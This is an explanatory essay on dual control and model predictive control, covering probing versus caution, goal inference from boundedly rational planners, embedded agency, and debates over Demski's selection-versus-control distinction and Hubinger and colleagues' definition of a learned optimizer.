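### Acting in order to learn

Around 1960, Alexander Feldbaum observed that a controller of an uncertain system must both direct the state toward the objective and probe the system to learn about it (*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, 2026). He called this *dual control*. An input has a *dual effect* if it changes the controller's future uncertainty as well as the state.

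In *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) claimed that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence holds exactly when the inputs do not affect the variance of the estimate. Derpich and Yüksel found that one direction of this claim is false, because certainty equivalence can hold even when the inputs do affect the variance. In their counterexample, the sensor gives no information on odd steps and only the sign of x on even ones. The sign is most informative when x is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the inputs affect how much the controller learns. But at the first step the estimate is zero, so certainty equivalence gives an input of zero. That input also keeps the next x centred on zero, so it is the best input for both control and learning.

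Controlling a system and learning about it usually conflict, and ordinary MPC does only the first. Suppose a coin lies under a cup. Guessing correctly which side is up earns 1 point, guessing wrongly loses 1, and looking under the cup first loses 0.1.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess without looking | 0 |
| Look, then guess heads | −0.1 |
| Look, then guess tails | −0.1 |
| Look, then guess the side that is showing | 0.9 |

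The first three plans are fixed sequences of actions. The last is a policy, because the guess depends on what the planner sees. A planner that compares only fixed sequences assigns looking a value of −0.1, so it never looks. If someone lifted the cup for it, it would plan again with the new information and guess correctly, but it doesn't account for this replanning when it compares plans.

Engineers call this method *open-loop feedback*. The controller uses every measurement it already has, but plans as if no more will arrive. In *closed-loop planning*, the planner chooses among policies and so takes future measurements into account. This use of "closed loop" is narrower than the usual one, which covers any controller that responds to measurements. According to Bar-Shalom and Tse, closed-loop policies can adapt actively, while feedback policies adapt only passively.

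The omission often does no harm. Suppose the controller of the doubling number has an exact sensor and a three-step task, and the random pushes have variance 1. The fixed-sequence planner calculates that the pushes will add 6 to the expected total cost, because its plans contain no corrections for them. The policy planner calculates the correct figure, 4. Both apply −1.5x, because the extra 2 is the same for every sequence. But if x is zero and the controller can skip the task at a fixed cost of 5, the fixed-sequence planner will skip it, even though doing the task has an expected cost of only 4.

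### A controller that never tries its own lever

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured the loss in a two-step problem:

x' = 0.7x + bu + 3.5 + noise

Here x starts at zero and the aim is to keep it small, but the constant 3.5 pushes it upward. In one of their seven cases, the controller doesn't know whether its input pushes x up or down, because its estimate of b has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. They simulated each controller 10,000 times:

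| Controller | First input | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 0 | 24.10 |
| Open-loop feedback | 0 | 24.10 |
| Approximate closed-loop planning | 2.40 | 18.70 |
| Best first input | 1.67 | 17.60 |

When the sign of an input's effect is unknown, the input achieves nothing on average and uses effort, so the first two controllers apply none. This gives them no information about b, so they apply no input at the second step either. An input of 1.67 is no more likely to help than to hurt at first, but its effect on x reveals b well enough to make the second input useful.

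In the other cases, the controller had some idea of b, so the inputs it chose for control also happened to give it information about b. The control cost of open-loop feedback was less than half a percent above that of the best first input in five of these cases and about 5% above it in the sixth. The approximate closed-loop planner did worse than open-loop feedback in all six. These problems had only two steps, which left little time to benefit from learning. Bar-Shalom and Tse concluded that no algorithm was superior in general.

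Uncertainty can also make the best input weaker, which is called *caution*. When the strength of an input's effect is uncertain, a stronger input makes the next state more uncertain. In the paper's first case, certainty equivalence gives a first input of 2.53, while the best is 1.63.

### What foresight costs

A planner with two possible inputs per step has about a million fixed input sequences over 20 steps. If it can also receive one of two readings after each input, its decision tree has about a trillion branches. Dynamic programming minimises over inputs and averages over readings at every level of that tree. According to *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019), exact solutions are practical only for very small problems with discrete states and actions.

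One compromise is to anticipate learning only for the first few steps. *Dual Stochastic MPC for Systems with Parametric and Structural Uncertainty*, by Arcari, Hewing and colleagues, uses a tree of possible outcomes for the first part of the horizon. After that, each branch has its own fixed sequence of actions, planned as if there will be no further learning. One branching step is enough for the coin example, because the plan can then include a guess of heads after one outcome and tails after the other.

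An approach that takes less computation is to reward the planner for visiting uncertain states. *Dual MPC for Active Learning of Nonparametric Uncertainties* (2025) describes this as adding the predicted uncertainty to the cost function. A bonus of 0.2 for looking would make even the fixed-sequence planner lift the cup. It would also make the planner look under cups whose coins it never has to guess, because the bonus doesn't depend on whether the information is useful.

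### The planner is part of the world

Flint raises the further problem that other drivers react to what the car does, so the result of the car's simulation will change the world it is simulating.

Suppose the car has to join a busy motorway. Its model predicts that every other car will keep its current speed, so every gap looks too small, but the driver behind would slow down if the car started to move over. As with the robot whose map showed a false door, planning again doesn't help. The designer can include the driver's reaction in the model, as Gundawar and colleagues included the opponent's reply in theirs. But if the driver is also predicting what the car will do, each prediction depends on the other, as with Kydland and Prescott's government and the people who anticipate its policy.

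*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the standard picture of an agent with Alexei, who plays a video game. He affects the game only through a gamepad and observes it only on the screen. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. The paper calls such agents *dualistic*. It contrasts him with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't model it exactly, and she is made of the same parts as everything else in it.

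An MPC controller is mostly like Alexei. In its equation x' = f(x, u), the input u comes from outside, and f does not include the computer that chooses u. But like Emmy, the controller has a model much simpler than the world.

Leaving the planner out of the model makes the search possible. In the doubling example, the controller can calculate the cost of u = 0 even though it will apply −1.5. If the model also predicted the controller's choice with certainty, u = 0 would have probability zero, and calculating the expected cost given u = 0 would require dividing by zero.

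*Embedded Agency* shows how an agent that reasons about itself can go wrong when choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note. The agent looks for proofs about what each choice would lead to. It can find a valid proof that taking the $5 gives it $5 and that taking the $10 gives it nothing, so it takes the $5. The claim about the $10 is true only because the agent doesn't take it, and in logic a false premise implies anything.

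A refinery controller avoids this difficulty because its designers decide in advance which variables it can set. But they can still put the boundary in the wrong place, as in the earlier example, where the model left out the crude solver's own unfinished calculation.

### Inferring goals from imperfect plans

Researchers also use models of planning to explain behaviour. An observer can calculate how likely the observed actions would be under each possible goal, then use Bayes' rule to find the most probable goal. The answer depends on how the observer thinks the agent plans. In the doubling-number example, the horizon-2 controller holds x at 1, so an observer who assumed perfect planning might conclude that its goal is 1, even though its cost is lowest at 0.

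*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, with both naive and sophisticated planners. In its main example, Alice walks toward a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop next to her route. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch of the same chain.

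A naive planner with changing preferences would behave this way. Say the closer doughnut shop is 8 steps away, the one on her route is 9 and the café is 11, and Alice divides each reward by 1 plus the number of steps. Doughnuts are worth 10 and the café 16. At first the café scores 1.33 and the closer doughnut shop 1.11, so she sets off for the café. After seven steps, the doughnut shop on her route scores 3.33 and the café 3.2, so she now prefers the doughnuts. She would only behave this way if the café's value were between about 13 and 20, so we can infer a lot about her preferences from her detour.

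Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to compare the model's inferences with people's:

- In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's route or that of Beth, who takes a longer way round to avoid the doughnut shop. They knew that the walker had accurate information and had preferred the café before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it.
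- In the second, 71 people explained one of the routes without knowing the walker's preferences or beliefs. Explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences were more common than temptation, and the model gave the same three explanations the highest scores.
- In the third, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. A model without inconsistent preferences inferred that the person preferred doughnuts.

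The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so it doesn't establish that most people would agree. The study also uses human judgement as its standard, although people can be wrong about what others want. Evans and colleagues list a better standard as a priority.

Later work also modeled the difficulty of planning. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches until it reaches a random limit, carries out the best partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens. Unlike an MPC controller, it keeps to its plan between searches.

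Their algorithm keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When it observes a new state, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted that state. It extends a plan only when the plan runs out, so it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal. In one puzzle, an agent uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to a blue gem, and then can't open the next door. The algorithm still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem.

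Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with a standard method that assumes the agent follows the best policy apart from random slips. They also gave one version of the standard method the observed paths in advance, to help it compute that policy. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path:

| Task | Possible goals | Re-planning model | Standard method | Standard method with paths in advance |
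|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The standard method failed on the larger tasks mainly because it couldn't finish computing the policies, so these results show that the re-planning model is faster but not that it describes agents better. The comparison with people is better evidence on that question. On ten paths in the gem puzzle, the re-planning model's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement, against 0.51 for the standard method, which had the paths in advance, but only eight people took part. When five people produced the paths themselves, the re-planning model ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the gem puzzle and 73% in the spelling task.

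The algorithm chooses from a short list of final goals and was tested in deterministic worlds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding sampling planners for more complicated worlds, as well as goals made up of smaller goals.

### Does an agent have to search?

Demski, who distinguished selection from control, once defined an agent as something that uses an internal search to accomplish an external control task. An MPC controller fits this definition exactly, though he later suggested that the definition might be too restrictive.

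Flint's example of a tree shows why. A tree replaces lost limbs, grows less where something blocks its light, and shifts its roots when its water source moves. As far as anyone knows, it does this without internal search or a division into perception and planning. Flint considers its behaviour more robust than that of any machine people have built.

Demski's former definition excludes both the tree and the three-region table for the doubling number, even though the table gives exactly the same control inputs as the optimizer it replaces. Flint's broader description, a device that steers its surroundings toward a target in many environments, can include both, but it is hard to see how it would exclude a thermostat.

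## Where does selection end and control begin in these systems?

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* because he thought people were using the word "optimization" for two different things. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had just defined an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They were concerned with machine learning, where training might produce a network that runs its own search. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer by their definition, because its designer did the searching.

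Demski agrees about bottle caps. He objects that the definition covers only selection and also leaves out much more powerful things, such as plants.

His argument starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to measure optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. This measure works well for selection. Suppose the horizon-2 controller of the doubling number compares inputs of 0, −0.5, −1, −1.5 and −2 and picks the best. Picking one option out of five amounts to 2.3 bits, where each bit halves the set of options, and anyone with the list will get the same figure.

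Control has no such list, because only one course of events takes place. From x = 1, the horizon-3 controller has a total cost of 4.333. The total would have been 349,525 over ten steps with no input, and 11.63 with the weak rule −1.1x. The controller avoids nearly all of the cost compared with no input, but less than two-thirds compared with the weak rule. Neither baseline is the correct one, and both describe events that never happened. A controller may also have no written objective to measure it by.

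Demski's examples range from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs. He guesses that a missile tracks its target with a simple model but calculates its steering from formulas, much as the rule −1.618x does for the doubling number. Only the chess program clearly searches, but he thinks the examples become agent-like earlier in the series. MPC also searches, so it belongs with the chess program. Demski observes that the strongest controllers usually have a search inside. If so, selection and control have to be distinguished within a single system.

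### Four criteria

Demski considers four ways to draw the line. At first sight, each of them divides an MPC controller neatly:

| Criterion | The search | The loop around it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | The model gives the full predicted cost of any candidate | Each measurement shows one step of one course of events |
| Effect on later choices | Trying an input of 0 leaves the cost of −1 unchanged | Applying 0 at x = 1 takes x to 2, which quadruples the lowest future cost |
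| What counts | Only the plan returned | The cost of every step |
| What defines it | What happens inside | How well the system does |

The first criterion has some basis. Demski notes that a search would turn into control if evaluating an option took infinite resources, because it would have to output an option without testing any. But selection can also have poor feedback. A chess program can't calculate the true value of a move, and an MPC controller with an approximate terminal cost has the same problem. Nor does control always have poor feedback. With an exact model and sensor, the controller of the doubling number can predict everything that will happen, but it still has to steer the number.

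The second criterion explains why mistakes in the loop are serious. With inputs limited to between −1 and 1, applying −0.9 instead of −1 at x = 0.96 takes x to 1.02, and no later input can bring it back. But control doesn't require actions to have lasting effects like this. Demski counts choosing among a row of slot machines as control because the player wins or loses money on every pull, even though pulling a lever doesn't change what any machine will pay later.

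Early trials can also affect a search. A warm start, for example, kept the robot on the longer route around the wall. Demski answers that the other options remain available and the algorithm just examines fewer of them. He regards the choice of what to evaluate next as a small control problem inside the search, since each evaluation uses computing time that can't be recovered. On this view, MPC has a controller that chooses what to evaluate, inside a selector that searches for a plan, inside a controller that acts on the system.

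The third criterion is whether optimization is *offline* or *online*. Control engineers call MPC's search online because it runs while the plant does, but in Demski's sense it is offline, because a bad candidate does no harm if the final plan is good. He considers this the best of the first three criteria, but evolution is a counterexample, since he classes it as selection even though it has no final output and every organism's life counts. A search with a deadline is also a mixed case, because the plant's state keeps changing while the solver compares plans.

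The fourth criterion contrasts a mechanism with a measure of success. A system can fit both, as MPC does, so it can't sort systems into two groups. The criterion led Demski to doubt that the distinction is about kinds of system at all.

### Map and territory

Before raising that doubt, Demski suggests that when a controller contains a search, selection differs from control as a map differs from the territory. The search selects plans in the model (the map), and the feedback loop controls what happens in the world (the territory).

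The doubling number gives each side a score. Suppose x really grows by a factor of 2.2 per step, while the model says 2. The table compares the best policy for the model with a slightly stronger one, starting from x = 1:

| Policy | Cost predicted by the model | Cost actually paid |
|---|---|---|
| −1.618x | 4.24 | 5.47 |
| −1.8x | 4.42 | 5.05 |

A search that returns −1.618x is a better selector than one that returns −1.8x, but using it as the controller instead would raise the real cost by 8%.

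The scores can also diverge when the model is exact. The horizon-2 controller finds the best two-step plan every time but leaves x at 1 forever. So the map must include the horizon and cost function as well as the equations of motion.

Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, argues that Demski's distinction between selection and control is usually best understood as one between searching in the territory and searching in a map. He imagines someone searching a pile for the heaviest rock that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They could use a balance to compare each rock in turn with the reference weight and the best rock so far, keeping the better one. Or they could weigh every rock first, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and run the same comparisons on the numbers. Both methods use the same algorithm, but the second searches a map of the pile, so it needs an extra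 step at the end to find the actual rock.

People can make a map before they know what they will use it for, and then use it for many tasks, but making it takes work. Searching the territory directly avoids that work and relies on fewer assumptions. The balance only has to compare two rocks correctly, while the spreadsheet can also contain imprecise weights or match an entry to the wrong rock.

An engineer could run the doubling number's search on the real system in the same way. They would start 21 identical copies of the system at x = 1, apply a different input to each, from 0 to −2 in steps of 0.1, and measure the cost over two steps. If the true growth factor were 2.2, the best input would be −1.1, with a cost of 3.42. The search in the model would return −1, which has a cost of 3.44 on the real system.

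This example also shows that the two distinctions don't always coincide. Testing the copies is a search in the territory, but it is selection by most of Demski's criteria, because each trial leaves the other options unchanged and only the winner matters. Evolution is a similar case. Wentworth replies that counterfactuals always exist in a model, and that evolution samples only a small part of the space of DNA sequences we imagine it searching. This is a good reason to doubt that selection has an objective list of options, but it doesn't make testing the copies a form of steering.

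Several readers of Wentworth's post questioned the distinction. One saw only a difference in where the information is stored, since a map is also a physical object. The controller's computer is physical too, but its program can return the predicted x from 2 to 1 by resetting a variable, and the real x can't be reset this way. Another reader thought the difference was one of degree, because both methods pass information from one form to another. A third described finding an ice cream stand with a phone and their eyes, and concluded that every search runs on a map in the brain. MPC fits this description fairly well, since each measurement becomes the model's starting state before it affects the plan. Whether a process uses a map then no longer separates searching from steering, and one has to ask which steps change the world.

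### What a trial costs

David Manheim, who had written about Demski's distinction in 2019, commented on Wentworth's post that most optimization alternates between a model and the world, and that the post left out the resources each sample requires. His own account follows the development of a rocket. Engineers first solve simplified equations, then simulate many designs, then build and test a few, and finally launch one, with only one trial in flight. Each trial takes more resources than those in the stage before.

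Manheim describes pure control as the case in which you can't sample a point without going there. In selection, sampling leaves the larger system unaffected. Rocket test launches are an intermediate case, because they could leave enough debris in orbit to endanger later tests.

He also adds a third category, *direct solution*, in which the optimum follows from the mathematics without a search. A reader asked whether this was a property of the problem or of the algorithm. The doubling number suggests that it belongs to the algorithm, because a formula, a quadratic program and a random sampler can all solve the same problem. Direct solution also qualifies Demski's remark about strong controllers. One of his readers argued that engineers search when they can't do the mathematics, and that a heated tub needs only a rule to turn the heater on when the water is too cold. Demski answered that search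 doesn't imply ignorance, since it works best with a good model, as in chess.

Selection can also surround a control loop. *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) gives the example of a musician who controls a performance but first had to select a piece, an instrument and a career. Ngo suggests that this selection sits inside another control process, in which people choose plans that preserve their idea of who they are. In MPC, an engineer does the outer selection by trying several horizons and penalties in simulation and installing the best controller. That controller then selects a plan at every step.

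A reader of Ngo's essay proposed a scale based on how much a choice must rely on a world model. A dancer who learns six dances and performs them all for a coach is near the selection end, because the only uncertainty left is whether the judges share the coach's taste. A dancer who picks one dance in advance must also predict how well she will learn it. On this scale, testing copies of the doubling number is closer to selection than planning in a model is, whereas Wentworth's distinction puts planning closer to selection.

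### Two kinds of analysis

Demski also suggests that the terms describe two ways of analysing a system. We treat a search algorithm as a controller when we ask how well its one output does in the real world. Looking for beliefs, goals and plans inside a controller treats it as a selector, even if those parts exist only in our description. A game-playing program needs both kinds of analysis because it searches a tree of moves and also has to win a real game.

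Hubinger and colleagues make a similar division between two objectives. The *mesa-objective* is the one a learned optimizer uses in its own search, and the *behavioural objective* is the one an ideal observer would infer from its actions. The two can differ greatly. For example, the horizon-2 controller's cost is lowest at zero, but its actions suggest that it is meant to keep x constant.

The behavioural objective is less informative than it sounds, because every system has one. Even a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which examines both behavioural and mechanistic definitions, gives a related warning against reading too much into the fit between a formal model and a system. It proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulation.

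A forum review of Demski's essay drops the term "control" and distinguishes *internal* from *external* optimization. Internal optimization is search. External optimization means that a system reliably moves something toward a small set of target states, whatever happens inside the system. The reviewer thought that every internal optimizer must also be an external one. Another participant objected that a search with a wrong model may not optimize anything outside itself.

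The example of the doubling number supports the objection. When the true growth factor is 2, the horizon-3 optimizer and the stored rule −1.5x both bring x to zero. When it is 3, x grows by half at every step under either one, even though the optimizer still finds the best plan in its model each time. The reviewer could reply that the search still moves the computer's memory toward a solution. That saves the claim by treating the computer as the whole system, which leaves out the plant that the controller was supposed to steer.

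### Three hard cases

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general, precise definition. Their definition is still the most precise of these proposals, so borderline controllers are a good test of it.

**The stored table.** With inputs limited to between −1 and 1, the three-region table gives exactly the same inputs as the horizon-3 optimizer. But the table is not an optimizer, since Hubinger and colleagues state that a model that stores a separate answer for every input will never be one. The computer that filled the table did the optimizing, as the designer did for the bottle cap. A large table may use a search tree to find the region containing the state, but that search doesn't compare options by their cost.

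The critic replies that two devices with identical behaviour get opposite verdicts. Defenders can answer that the behaviour is identical only for this task. If an engineer changes the input penalty from u² to 0.5u², the optimizer's first input near zero changes from −1.5x to −1.65x, with no other change to the program. The table contains no penalty to change. One of the paper's authors gave a similar reason for focusing on search. He argued that in a very different situation, a selector will still choose something that scores well on its objective, while a controller without search seems more likely to stop working. He had little confidence in this argument, and said that he and his co-authors had found no good distinction based on behaviour alone.

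The argument weakens as the table gets larger. If the target is one of the table's variables, the table can follow a new target without searching. With enough extra variables, it could also handle new penalties and limits, as long as it fit in memory.

Hubinger and colleagues have a simple model of when a training process does better to build a search than to prepare the answers itself. Suppose a training process can supply P bits of optimization and has to prepare for N situations, each of which needs its own policy. If it builds a search that supplies s bits in each situation, at a cost of f(s), then each situation gets

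(P − f(s))/N + s

bits. Let P be 1,000, and let a 20-bit search cost 300. With 10 situations, storing answers gives each one 100 bits, against 90 with the search. With 100 situations, storing gives 10 bits and the search gives 27. The formula makes strong simplifications, but it explains why defenders care where the optimization takes place. A search can put all its effort into the situation at hand, while a stored policy has to divide the effort among situations that may never occur.

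MPPI doesn't quite fit Demski's definition of selection, because it returns a plan it never tested, but it is still an optimizer by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues. Its update is a gradient step, and they count learning algorithms, most of which follow gradients, as optimizers. MPPI also scores every sample with an explicit cost, J. It is still searching, though badly, when it averages two good routes and steers the robot into a wall.

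What MPPI optimizes is less clear. With infinitely many samples, its update follows the slope of a smoothed cost that the program never explicitly computes. In the earlier example with two valleys, a wide enough spread removed one valley from the smoothed cost, while J still had both. People who classify MPPI as an optimizer would probably say that its objective is J and that the smoothing is part of how it searches. On that view MPPI is still an optimizer, but knowing its objective isn't enough to predict which valley it will end up in.

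A real-time iteration solver makes one correction per measurement, so it never completes a search for any single state, though the definition doesn't require it to. But once a measurement arrives, the simplest version only applies a formula it has already prepared, so someone examining the program at that moment would see no search.

Whether the controller counts as an optimizer therefore depends on how long a period we examine. Over a full cycle, the program evaluates its model and cost function and improves a plan. If we also included everything before the controller was switched on, the stored table would count as an optimizer too. Defenders can stop at the full cycle because the solver repeats its preparation with its own model and cost function after every measurement. The test is then whether the running system still uses its objective, so that a new objective would lead to suitably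 different actions. This test gives an answer in all three cases, though it departs somewhat from the original emphasis on search.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer is easy to apply to a program whose cost function an engineer can find and edit. They say it is hard to tell whether a trained network is an optimizer, because we have a limited understanding of its internals. They also assume, but don't claim to have shown, that search is enough to produce a coherent objective, and they leave open whether search is necessary.

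### What each position has to give up

| Position | Boundary it can defend | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Map against territory | Selection ends when an input reaches the real system | Selection among real things, as in evolution or tests on copies of a plant |
| Cost of a trial | Control begins where a trial can't be undone | A sharp line, since trials can be more or less costly |
| Two kinds of analysis | A line between questions, not between systems | Any claim that a system simply is a selector or a controller |
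| Internal search | A system is an optimizer if it uses an explicit objective while it runs | The rule that identical behaviour gets the same verdict, and any test from outside |

For MPC, the first boundary is the easiest to locate because, even in real-time iteration, the predicted states are numbers in memory and the valve or motor moves only once per step.

Even after we locate the boundary, we can't judge the two sides separately. The crude solver from the section on stability would be an adequate selector if x stayed still, and the policy it was approaching would be an adequate controller, but together they made x swing more and more widely.
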